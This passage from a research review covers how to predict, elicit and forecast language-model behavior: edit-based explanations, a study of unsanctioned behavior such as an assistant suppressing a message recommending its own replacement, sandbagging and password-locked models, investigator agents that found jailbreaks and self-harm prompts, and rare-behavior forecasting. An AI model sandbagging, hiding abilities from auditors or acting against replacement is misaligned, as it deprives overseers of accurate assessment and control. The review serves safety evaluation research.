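A useful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do after an edit. Karvonen and colleagues used this idea to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations. An activation oracle answers questions about them, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in sentences, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them into labeled features. Claude Opus 4.8 received a transcript and a claim about an edit, sometimes with access to one of the tools, and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

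None of the tools improved Gemma's predictions. The researchers scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. For Gemma, that chance was 81.4% with the transcript alone and between 80.8% and 81.2% with a tool. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with all three tools, falling from 79.3% to 65.4% with the natural-language autoencoder.

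The tools often described both the feature that an edit would change and the behavior, but rarely the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included the cause in only three. In an earlier test, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming anyone, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behavior. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led to the predicting model's answer that the default didn't matter.

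The predicting model could read activations but not change them, because changing them might come close to running the experiment the model was supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't apply to methods that explain behavior by changing activations.

Training the model under study to predict its own flips worked better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behavior and Qwen3.5 397B on about 40,000. On investigations they hadn't seen during training, both models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript.

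The models also improved on a different task, in which the prompt contained a hint about the answer. The hint was either the user's opinion on a personal dispute or a cue such as a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. The models had to say whether removing the hint would change their answer. Half of the hints had influenced the answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
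|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3 8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the smaller model almost always answered that removing the hint would change its response, while the larger one rarely did. Even after training, the larger model correctly identified only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had influenced it.

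These gains don't appear to come from introspection. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about themselves and on claims about each other, and neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. Both may have learned how the target model tends to behave. Mayne and colleagues had suggested that accurate self-prediction would probably require a new training objective, and this one helps. However, judging a proposed edit is easier than finding the smallest edit that changes the behavior.

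Training the models to write explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but made stronger models' predictions worse by confidently describing effects that often didn't occur.

### Varying twelve factors at once

CHIVE starts with one prompt and looks for edits that change the model's behavior. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute instead studied which circumstances affect behavior across many situations. They focused on what they call unsanctioned behavior, in which a model acts on its own in ways that people would disapprove of, and built 11 test environments with opportunities for it. In one, an assistant that selects messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

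Twelve factors varied independently at random. Six were strategic, meaning that they should affect whether unsanctioned behavior would serve a goal-directed system's interests:

- whether the prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people in the scenario want
- whether the model faces a threat such as replacement
- whether someone will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
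- whether its reasoning is private

The non-strategic factors were instructions about avoiding misaligned behavior, about acting independently and about how to reason; the amount of irrelevant material; the date; and the name of the tag for written reasoning. The researchers collected 628,653 responses from 23 models and used another model to label the behavior.

They estimated the effect of each factor with a logistic regression. If F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the factors, the probability of unsanctioned behavior is

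P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)))).

Here b is the baseline log-odds for a particular model and environment, and each c is the amount a setting adds to the log-odds. With b = −3 and no other effects, the probability is 4.7%. A setting that adds 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 9.1%. The same setting would raise a probability of 50% to 67%. The regression is Bayesian and gives each effect a prior distribution centered on zero, so estimates stay close to zero unless the data support a larger effect.

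The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with that goal, telling the model to avoid misaligned behavior, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people. Of the statistically significant effects that goals and goal conflicts had on a model in an environment, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behavior. Changing the action's chance of success had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues regard this as some evidence that concern for consequences doesn't strongly drive the behavior, but they note that their prompts often mentioned the chance of success briefly while describing goal conflicts over several paragraphs. The difference in effect may therefore partly reflect how prominent each edit was.

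To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much the strategic ones improved the regression's fit, both on their own and when added to the others. They averaged the two improvements and divided by the improvement from all 12 factors together. Suppose strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all of them together by 100. Adding the strategic factors to the others then improves the fit by 100 minus 50, or 50 units. The strategic share is the average of 60 and 50, divided by 100, or 55%. For most models the measured share was between 30% and 70%, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

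More capable models appeared more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of that result came from one environment. In it, a user tells an email assistant to send a message opposing a purchase of computer chips, and not sending it counts as unsanctioned behavior. Recent Claude models often asked the user to confirm first, which could be a sensible response to a tense situation. Excluding this and three other ambiguous environments made the effects of goals and goal conflicts much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

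The first versions of the environments rarely produced unsanctioned behavior, so the researchers revised them until they did. To limit selection effects, they tested revisions on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. The estimates may still not apply to ordinary use, where nobody has adjusted the situation to encourage misbehavior.

### What an edit shows about a cause

If an edit changes a behavior rate and the change recurs in fresh samples, the behavior depends on something that differs between the two prompts. It can be hard to tell what that is. The goal conflict edits, for example, also added several messages to the prompt and made the Claude 4.5 models somewhat more likely to write that they might be in a test. Varying the factors independently separates the effect of a goal conflict from that of, say, a threat of replacement, but it can't separate changes that always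 occur together within one edit. That requires a control edit, such as adding messages of the same length about a harmless disagreement.

The effect of one cause can also depend on another. In the randomNum example, Gemma made the mistake frequently only when both names suggested limits. The original error rate was 87%. Replacing max alone lowered it by about 70 percentage points, and replacing min alone lowered it by about 80. These reductions sum to 150 points, more than the original rate, so it makes no sense to divide the mistake into a part due to each name.

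Järviniemi and colleagues' regression has no interaction terms, so it estimates an average effect over the combinations they sampled. The prompt gave the model a goal in 89% of those samples. If goal conflict mattered only when the model had a goal, the estimate would mostly describe that case and mislead about models without one. The researchers tested a few interactions involving whether the action would work and found none significant, but left most others untested. In a few selected combinations of model and environment, even a regression with additional factors explained only about half of the variation that the settings could have predicted, and interactions may account for some of the rest.

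When a behavior has redundant causes, an edit that removes only one of them may have no effect. Suppose a model refuses any request that mentions either a weapon or a poison, and a prompt mentions both. Deleting either word doesn't stop the refusal, so testing the words one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Testing the prompt with both words, each word alone, and neither word would show that each is enough to cause a refusal.

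A model's explanation of its choice can be incomplete for similar reasons. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning visible, to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and mentioned the show's popularity in its reasoning. When they moved the show from first to last in the list, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses. Position clearly mattered, although the model didn't mention it in its reasoning. Popularity might also have contributed, which an investigator could test by putting an obscure show first.

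What causes a behavior in one prompt may not cause it in others. In another CHIVE investigation, a model converting a program to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. The agent found the same replacement in other MATLAB prompts but never in prompts for R or JavaScript. These results are better evidence of a general pattern than any edit to the original prompt would be.

None of these experiments identifies the computation inside the model, and Karvonen and colleagues limit their explanations to claims about behavior. Gemma might associate the parameter names with a range because of what the words mean, or because similar names appear in its training data in functions that do return numbers between min and max. Renaming the parameters to a and b would reduce the mistake in either case. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would probably have to examine the training data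 or change the activations at those names without changing the prompt.

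## Eliciting hidden capabilities and rare behaviors

A model that fails a test question may still be able to answer it. It might succeed with another wording, or someone might have trained it to do badly on tests. Researchers call an ability latent if the model has it but doesn't show it on the test prompt. They search for latent capabilities in much the same way as they search for rare behaviors, which appear on so few prompts, or in so few responses to each prompt, that an ordinary test misses them.

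### The same question in several wordings

Faghih and colleagues used their filtered paraphrases to test 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. All the models used deterministic decoding.

Rewording the questions usually changed a model's average accuracy by less than five percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Its answers to individual questions were much less stable. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, gave both right and wrong answers in 47.55% of the GSM8K paraphrase sets. That figure may be too low, because a separate breakdown in the paper implies about 65% for the same model and problems. GPT-4.1 was steadier but had conflicting results on 15% of the GSM8K sets.

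The averages don't show this because the changes go in both directions. GPT-4.1 answered 76% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording. Its most common result across the paraphrases was not correct for 5.8% of those questions, but it was correct for 13.5% of the questions the model had originally failed, so the gains nearly canceled out the losses. The gains also suggest that memorization isn't the whole explanation, since a model that had only memorized the published wording would do worse on other wordings.

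Three measures describe how much a model's success depends on wording:

- Accuracy on any rewording is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in at least one wording.
- Average accuracy is the share of wordings it answers correctly for each question, averaged over the questions.
- Accuracy on all rewordings is the share of questions that it answers correctly in every wording.

A model that correctly answered exactly half the wordings of each question would score 100%, 50% and 0%. The table gives some measured results.

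| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Any rewording | Average | All rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 73.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 35.7% | 63.0% | 38.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.0% | 17.4% | 7.6% |

The mathematics results are harder to use because the paper gives two different figures for accuracy on all rewordings. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, they are 70.0% and 87.2%.

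Reasoning before answering made the answers more consistent across rewordings. Without reasoning, the share of TruthfulQA questions that Qwen3 32B answered correctly on at least one rewording was 31 percentage points higher than the share it answered correctly on every rewording. With reasoning, the gap was 18 points, although the two results cover different numbers of questions.

Faghih and colleagues treat the share of questions a model answers correctly under at least one rewording as a rough upper limit on what it knows. To recover some of the answers a model misses, they had models write several paraphrases of a question and then answer it with those paraphrases in view. This self-paraphrasing raised the share of correct answers on part of SimpleQA for six of seven models. The next table shows four of them.

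| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Not attempted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

Much of the gain came from attempting more questions. GPT-3.5 gave more correct answers, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's result is better evidence of recovered knowledge, because its correct answers rose by 2.4 points while its wrong answers hardly changed.

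### Lucky answers

Accuracy on any rewording can overstate what a model knows, because more attempts mean more chances to guess correctly. A model that guesses independently on a question with four options is right at least once in five tries with probability

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76.

Suppose a model gets at least one of five rewordings right on 80% of such questions. If it answers some questions correctly in every rewording and guesses on the rest, the first group makes up only about 16% of the questions, since 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.76 ≈ 0.80.

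Faghih and colleagues argue that lucky guesses are unlikely in their tests because the models write their own answers. A model asked for a capital city, for instance, could name any of thousands of cities. That argument is weaker for questions with few plausible answers. One TruthfulQA question is whether people can turn into vampires, and a model that answered yes or no at random would almost certainly be right at least once in eight tries. A paraphrase that accidentally makes the question easier could also lead to a correct answer.

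Repeating a successful rewording helps to rule out luck but doesn't prove that the rewording revealed a hidden capability. On a multiple-choice question, the new wording might make the model prefer option B, which happens to be correct. An investigator can check for this by shuffling the options, or by applying the same kind of rewording to new questions and comparing the model's accuracy on the reworded and original versions.

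### Passwords and near misses

A model sandbags when it performs below its ability on a test, whether because of instructions, training or its own strategy. To study sandbagging, researchers train password-locked models, which do badly unless the prompt contains a particular string, the password. Researchers can measure the model's real ability by adding the password, so they know how much an elicitation method should recover.

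A local search is very unlikely to find the password. Suppose the password is eight random lowercase letters, which gives 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. If the model's accuracy rises only when all eight letters are correct, a string with seven correct letters scores no better than one with none, and the search needs more than 100 billion attempts on average. If accuracy instead rose slightly with each correct letter, the search could find the letters one at a time and would need at most 200 changes.

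The search procedures described earlier all depend on information that isn't available when a model is locked with a password. SECA keeps a rewording only if it scores higher than the best so far, and bisection needs a prompt that has already changed the model's behavior. Token probabilities would help if the right answer became slightly more likely as the string approached the password, but whoever locks the model can also train it not to show this increase.

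Even many failed attempts on the locked prompt don't show that the model lacks the capability. According to *The Invisible Leash* (2025), 8,192 failures in a row put the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate at about 0.037%. But that limit applies only to the prompt that produced those responses, and the same model might answer every question correctly when given the password.

Other triggers are much easier to find. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model to answer incorrectly whenever the prompt indicated that it was being evaluated. The model answered correctly 85% of the time without such a cue and 4% of the time with one, even though the test cues were worded differently from those in training. A single edit, removing the sentence about the evaluation,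 would recover the ability.

### Prompting compared with training

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find password-locked models without knowing the password. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them sandbagged, and the password raised their accuracy by at least ten percentage points on at least one test. The other three were benign, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

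The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three benign ones. Prompting didn't reliably restore the hidden abilities. The sandbagging models were hard to recognize because they imitated the answers of a real, weaker model. Training them to copy that model's full token probabilities, not just its chosen tokens, made them even harder to detect from their outputs.

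The investigators then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could train the models on up to 16 worked answers from Claude Opus 4.1. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. Training on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, didn't work.

Even so, the team classified only two of the five models correctly in this phase. Training also improved some of the benign models, so a rise in accuracy wasn't proof of sandbagging. This matters less if the goal is only to learn how well a model can perform, since its accuracy after training is informative whether or not it was sandbagging.

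These results may not carry over to a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals. Taylor and colleagues note that a password lock may be easier to remove than this kind of sandbagging, but that a model that reasons openly about its plan may be easier to catch than a password-locked one. They studied only ten models, including those from a practice game, with one team of investigators. Their tests also had clear correct answers, whereas a dangerous task that nobody has yet completed might have no correct demonstration to train on.

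### Changing activations instead of prompts

An investigator with white-box access can also try to remove a lock by changing the model's activations while it runs. Le and colleagues compare the activations for prompts on which the model performs honestly with those for prompts on which it sandbags. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. If h is the list of activations at one layer, its coordinate along v is h·v. Their method replaces that coordinate with its average value t from the honest prompts:

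h′ = h − (h·v)v + tv.

Most tests applied this change at five layers chosen by a search. Across 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the change recovered 94 to 101% of the multiple-choice accuracy lost to the lock. This is about as much as training recovers, but without changing the model's weights.

Partial progress toward unlocking also gave little benefit inside the model. In one model, the coordinate was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. As the researchers moved it from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then rose steeply. Setting the coordinate to zero, which is 29% of the way, recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy.

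For the password-locked models, the honest activations came from prompts that contained the password. An outside auditor wouldn't have the password, and one who did could run the test with it. The method is more useful if an auditor has a few honest responses on some other subject. Two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged examples were enough to find the direction, and a direction found with school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge. But the direction didn't transfer between models prompted to sandbag and models trained to sandbag.

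The method also failed on models whose training disrupts the relevant activations every time the model runs, because later layers undid the correction. It recovered only 44% of the lost accuracy on a password-locked Gemma 2 9B released by other researchers.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) searched the connections between attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, for a mechanism that suppresses capability. They measured which heads' activations varied together on 400 exam questions, first when the prompt asked for correct answers and then when it encouraged wrong ones. In all four models they tested, sandbagging weakened the connections within groups of related heads.

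Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections recovered more accuracy than switching off random sets of the same size did on average. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 percentage points. The amount recovered varied between models, and the method requires an honest prompt for comparison. An instruction in the prompt caused the sandbagging in this experiment, so removing that instruction would have been simpler.

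### Investigator models

Searches that edit one prompt can miss behavior that appears only with a different subject or style. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, called an investigator, to write prompts that produce a requested response from a target model. The training has three stages:

1. The researchers run many ordinary prompts on the target and train the investigator to predict each prompt from the response.
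2. The investigator writes several prompts for each requested response, and further training favors the ones that make the target most likely to give it.
3. The researchers repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

For a prompt x and a requested response y, the reward in the last stage is

log p(y|x) − λ log q(x|y),

where p is the target's probability of giving the response, q is the earlier investigators' probability of writing the prompt, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the investigator often settled on telling the target to repeat the requested text. With it, later versions found other methods, such as starting with a topic heading that the response would naturally follow.

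The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B support 3,600 false claims based on TruthfulQA. An extra stage wrote a response that supported the claim, and the investigator then looked for a prompt that would produce it. With 25 prompts per claim, the full method succeeded at least once for 85% of the claims. With only the first stage of training, the investigator reached 82%, so most of the success came from learning which prompts usually lead to which responses. Combining three versions of the investigator, with 75 prompts per claim in total, raised the success rate to 93%.

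These rates count any success in 25 or 75 attempts, so they are a poor guide to how often a typical prompt works. The judge was the same Llama model as the target, and some successes may not be factual errors. For the claim about vampires, one successful prompt was a first-person account by someone who had just been bitten, and the model continued the story, which it could do without believing in vampires.

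Investigators can be useful against models they weren't trained on. Prompts optimized against Llama 3.1 8B also jailbroke a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 98% of 50 harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 26%, counting the best of 25 attempts. But an investigator is no better than a local search at finding a random password, because the ordinary prompts it learns from don't contain one.

### The propensity bound

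An investigator also needs a way to tell promising prompts from hopeless ones when the behavior never appears in the sampled responses. The research organization Transluce developed the propensity bound for this purpose. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) explains that the method draws responses from a proposal model that shows the behavior more readily than the target does. It then scores those responses with a judge and corrects for how likely the target is to produce them.

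A standard inequality gives a bound of this kind. If p(y|x) and q(y|x) are the probabilities of response y under the target and the proposal, and s(x, y) is a positive judge score, then

log E_p[s(x, y)] ≥ E_q[log s(x, y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)].

The left side is the log of the target's average score. The right side uses only responses from the proposal, so the program can estimate it even if the target has never shown the behavior.

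Suppose only two responses show the behavior. Each scores 1, and every other response scores almost zero. The target produces one of them once in a million runs and the other three times in a million, a total of four in a million. If the proposal produces each response half the time, the bound is about 3.5 in a million. Now suppose a reworded prompt makes both responses 100 times as likely. The bound also rises a hundredfold, but two thirds of batches of 1,000 responses would still not contain the behavior, so an investigator that only counted successes would usually miss the improvement.

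The bound can be far below the true rate if the proposal favors responses that the target almost never gives. Once the investigator finds prompts that work, ordinary responses from the target become useful too, and *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* adds them to the training. The bound doesn't help find a perfectly isolated trigger, because a prompt that nearly matches it leaves the target's probabilities unchanged.

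Transluce used the bound to train investigators against Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the investigators found ordinary-seeming prompts that led the models to encourage self-harm.

### A catalog of unexpected behavior

In July 2026, Transluce published a catalog of more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior, with over 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the two searches that found them. One used white-box access to evolve prompts toward a chosen behavior, and the other generated and tested many prompts using only the models' responses. The behaviors range from making up a user's name to encouraging suicide. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an ethical dilemma in Russian.

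The judge, Gemma 4 31B, used a list of yes-or-no questions for each behavior. Searches tended to exploit gaps in these lists. For example, using an early list, the judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouraging self-harm. Human reviewers therefore checked the transcripts the search had selected, and a language model revised the questions until the judge's labels consistently matched the reviewers' labels.

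Chowdhury and colleagues then grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many new responses to estimate each behavior's rate. Some behaviors appear in only 1% of responses, and others in almost all of them. A local search could start from each pattern. For example, the researchers haven't explained the switch to Russian, but changing the dilemma, the layout of the prompt or the ethical theory it mentions might show the cause.

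### Ability and tendency

The number of patterns in WeirdChat doesn't measure how often users encounter them, because the searches selected prompts that cause unusual behavior. A model's capability is what it can do under favorable conditions, so one prompt or a little training that reliably brings out an ability is enough to demonstrate it. Its propensity is what it tends to do, and investigators have to measure it over a specified range of prompts.

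The post *thinking about propensity evaluations* quotes an example in which a model's capability and propensity differ. GPT-3.5 usually refused to write harmful content, although jailbreaks showed that it could. Conversely, *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that models under pressure frequently chose high-risk tools even though they couldn't have carried out the dangerous actions without those tools. A test of unaided ability would have missed that tendency.

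Propensity depends on the scenarios used to measure it. Bloom, a tool from Anthropic, generates test scenarios automatically and reports the share of runs in which the behavior scores at least 7 out of 10. Different scenarios could give a different rate, since the circumstances that Järviniemi and colleagues varied can change behavior considerably. Password-locked models are an extreme case because they tend to fail without the password, whatever their ability.

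### Forecasting the highest rate

Even a very weak tendency matters if a model receives billions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test to forecast how a model will behave over many more queries.

They start by measuring the behavior rate p of every query in the test. In most of their experiments on dangerous information, they read the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model, because estimating tiny rates by sampling takes too many responses. They convert each rate to a score,

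ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, they assume that for large n

log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b,

where a is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of n. Converting the scores back to rates gives a forecast of the highest rate among n queries,

p(n) = exp(−C·n^(−k)),

with k = −1/a and C = exp(b/a). The negative log of the highest rate therefore shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten.

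Suppose −log p(n) is 10 for 100 queries and 8 for 1,000, a factor of 0.8. The forecast continues as follows.

| Queries | −log p(n) | Highest behavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.034% |
| 10,000 | 6.4 | 0.17% |
| 100,000 | 5.1 | 0.60% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

In this example, the behavior would probably not appear in 1,000 responses to the riskiest test query, but it would appear in about 17 of 1,000 responses to the riskiest of a million queries.

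### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest rate among 90,000. For dangerous information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured rate. Across all their settings, including tests with as few as 100 queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

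The direction of the errors matters because an underestimate could make a model seem safe. The main method underestimated the highest rate 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time.

The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The queries differed in their system prompts, which gave the model various jobs and personalities. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A forecast is most useful when no test prompt has made the misaligned choice more likely than not, and in those cases the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

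They ran a smaller test with responses sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any response that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed 0.5. Sampling responses is closer to how people use a model, but a response can contain a key term without giving usable instructions.

### The assumption about the tail

To make their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three types that the extremes of a large sample approach under fairly general conditions. For this type, the relationship between the score and log(1/n) becomes a straight line. The measured rates often fit this pattern, but not always. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a different random set of test queries can give a noticeably different forecast.

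The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who change their prompts after each refusal violate this assumption, as do users who find new purposes for a model. An investigator also cannot fit the line to prompts from a search like SECA, because the search selected them for high rates. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to billions would go far beyond the tested range.

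An isolated trigger can make the forecast badly wrong even if the distribution doesn't change. Suppose one query in ten million contains a phrase that always produces the behavior, and the rates on all other queries follow the assumed pattern. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of including the phrase, so the ten highest scores would almost certainly come from other queries. The fitted line could then predict a highest rate of 2% for a set of queries that contains the phrase and therefore has a true highest rate of 100%.

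## The measured shape of decision boundaries

A search finds individual points where a model's behavior changes. Researchers have also tried to measure the wider shape of the boundaries these points lie on, including how close a typical prompt is to a boundary and whether the same kinds of change push different prompts across it. The boundary is easy to define for a multiple-choice question, because the model only chooses between a few letters, but harder to define for free text, where almost any string of words is a possible output.

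### Boundaries between whole responses

*Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats every possible response as a separate class. A prompt lies on the boundary if its two most probable responses are equally probable. Qwen3 8B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and supports sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, which allows about 10^169,790 different responses. No computer could calculate the probability of each one, let alone compare them all in pairs.

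The boundary depends only on the top two responses, y₁ and y₂, so the researchers define the decision potential of a prompt x as

Φ(x) = (log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|x))².

The potential is zero on the boundary and grows as the top response becomes more probable relative to the second. If y₁ is ten times as probable as y₂, for example, the potential is about 5.3. To estimate it, a program samples K responses, calculates the probability of each, and uses the two most probable.

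The estimate is exact if the sample contains the true top two responses. A response with probability q is missing from all K samples with probability (1 − q)^K, so 2,500 samples will almost never miss a response that has a probability of 1%. But if the top response is 100 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the response has a probability of 0.0027%, and 2,500 samples will miss it 94% of the time. Liang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest analyzing long responses one token at a time.

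A test of the method on Llama 3.2 1B used 20,000 samples per prompt as the reference. With 10,000 samples, the error in Φ was below 64 about 90% of the time. This limit is loose because an error of 64 could make an exact tie look as if the top response were about 3,000 times as probable as the next. The true error may be larger, since the reference can also miss probable responses.

The most probable response isn't always the one a system produces. Suppose a model starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. Two continuations are equally likely after A, and only one is possible after B. The most probable whole response starts with B (40%, against 30% for each response that starts with A), but greedy decoding chooses A. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of each A response rises to 35% and that of the B response falls to 31%, so the B response is no longer the most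 probable. Liang, Wu and colleagues state that temperature doesn't move the boundary. That holds if temperature rescales the probabilities of whole responses, but ordinary sampling rescales the probabilities of individual tokens at each step.

A tie between two responses may also make no practical difference. "Yes" and "Yes, it is" count as separate classes, although they are the same behavior. A behavior rate avoids this because a judge groups responses by behavior. Most other studies of boundary shape avoid it by looking only at the next token, such as the letter of an answer.

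### A first-order account of flips

The simplest account of why an edit causes a flip treats the model as approximately linear near the starting prompt. Let M be the margin of the right answer over its closest competitor, and let h be the model's internal state, meaning its activations at one layer. An edit changes the state by Δh. If g is the gradient of the margin with respect to h, the new margin is approximately

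M + g·Δh.

The answer should flip when −g·Δh is greater than M. An edit that lowers the margin by 1.5 points would flip an answer that leads by 1 point but not one that leads by 2. A large change in the state may have no effect if it is perpendicular to the gradient.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply this reasoning to the log probability of the right answer. To first order, a rewording can't change that log probability by more than |g|·|Δh|, the length of the gradient times the size of the displacement. They measured both quantities in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates for each question. In Llama 3.2 3B, the displacement between templates grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to offset this, so the limit on the change rose with depth. They conclude that language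 models push rewordings apart, whereas an image classifier mostly draws pictures of the same class together.

A high limit allows large changes in the output but doesn't show that they occur, because the displacement may point in a direction that has little effect on the output. The comparison with image classifiers is also uneven. Liu and Chu scaled the image features to length 1 before measuring distances but don't describe doing so for the language models. Some of the growth may therefore come from the activations getting larger overall.

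The paper's results on types of edit are easier to use. Typos usually displaced the state most, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, then paraphrases that replaced one to three words. The main text and appendix contradict each other on whether misaligning a template's tokens displaces the state more than swapping in synonyms. The ranking of typos above paraphrases fits the finding in *Brittlebench* that typos do more damage.

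The average limit also rose with a standard score for prompt sensitivity, which measures how often switching between two templates changes whether a model answers correctly. This evidence is weak because the researchers found the relationship within families of only two or three models.

To test for a causal effect, they copied the internal state from one version of a prompt into another. In Qwen1.5 4B, the difference in log probability between the versions was 2.49 without copying. Copying reduced it to 1.66 when done a quarter of the way through the computation, and to 0.73 when done three quarters of the way through. The copied states therefore carry much of the difference between prompts. But copying removes the whole displacement between the two states, so the experiment can't show whether its size or its direction matters more.

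### How margins predict flips

If an edit has a similar effect on many prompts, the answers with the smallest margins should flip first. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found this pattern in models that read both images and text. Adding irrelevant text changed a yes-or-no margin from m to approximately am + b, with the same a and b for many inputs. The boundary therefore moved from a margin of 0 to −b/a. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.4, for example, the boundary would move to 0.5, so a "yes" that led by 0.3 would flip, while one that led by 0.7 would not. Flip rates were highest for the smallest margins in every model and benchmark tested.

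Margins can also predict the total number of flips when the model changes instead of the prompt. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines models whose weights have been made less precise or partly removed to save memory. A first-order count, based on how many decisions have small margins, predicted the flip rate closely, with a median ratio of measured to predicted flips between 0.93 and 1.09 on each collection of texts. Such a count can be accurate without identifying which decisions will flip.

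Even so, small margins don't explain all of the effect of pushback. Where pushback had the largest overall effect in Huang and Zhang's experiment, about half of that effect came from cases on which the model had seemed certain. There may be many more of these cases, so a small effect on each adds up.

### Testing the linear estimate

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested whether the first-order account could identify which rewrites cause errors. They took 500 MMLU questions with six published rewrites of each and, for each model, kept the questions it answered correctly in their original form. Qwen3 32B failed on 193 of 2,394 rewrites (8.1%), and Gemma 4 31B failed on 185 of 2,568 (7.2%).

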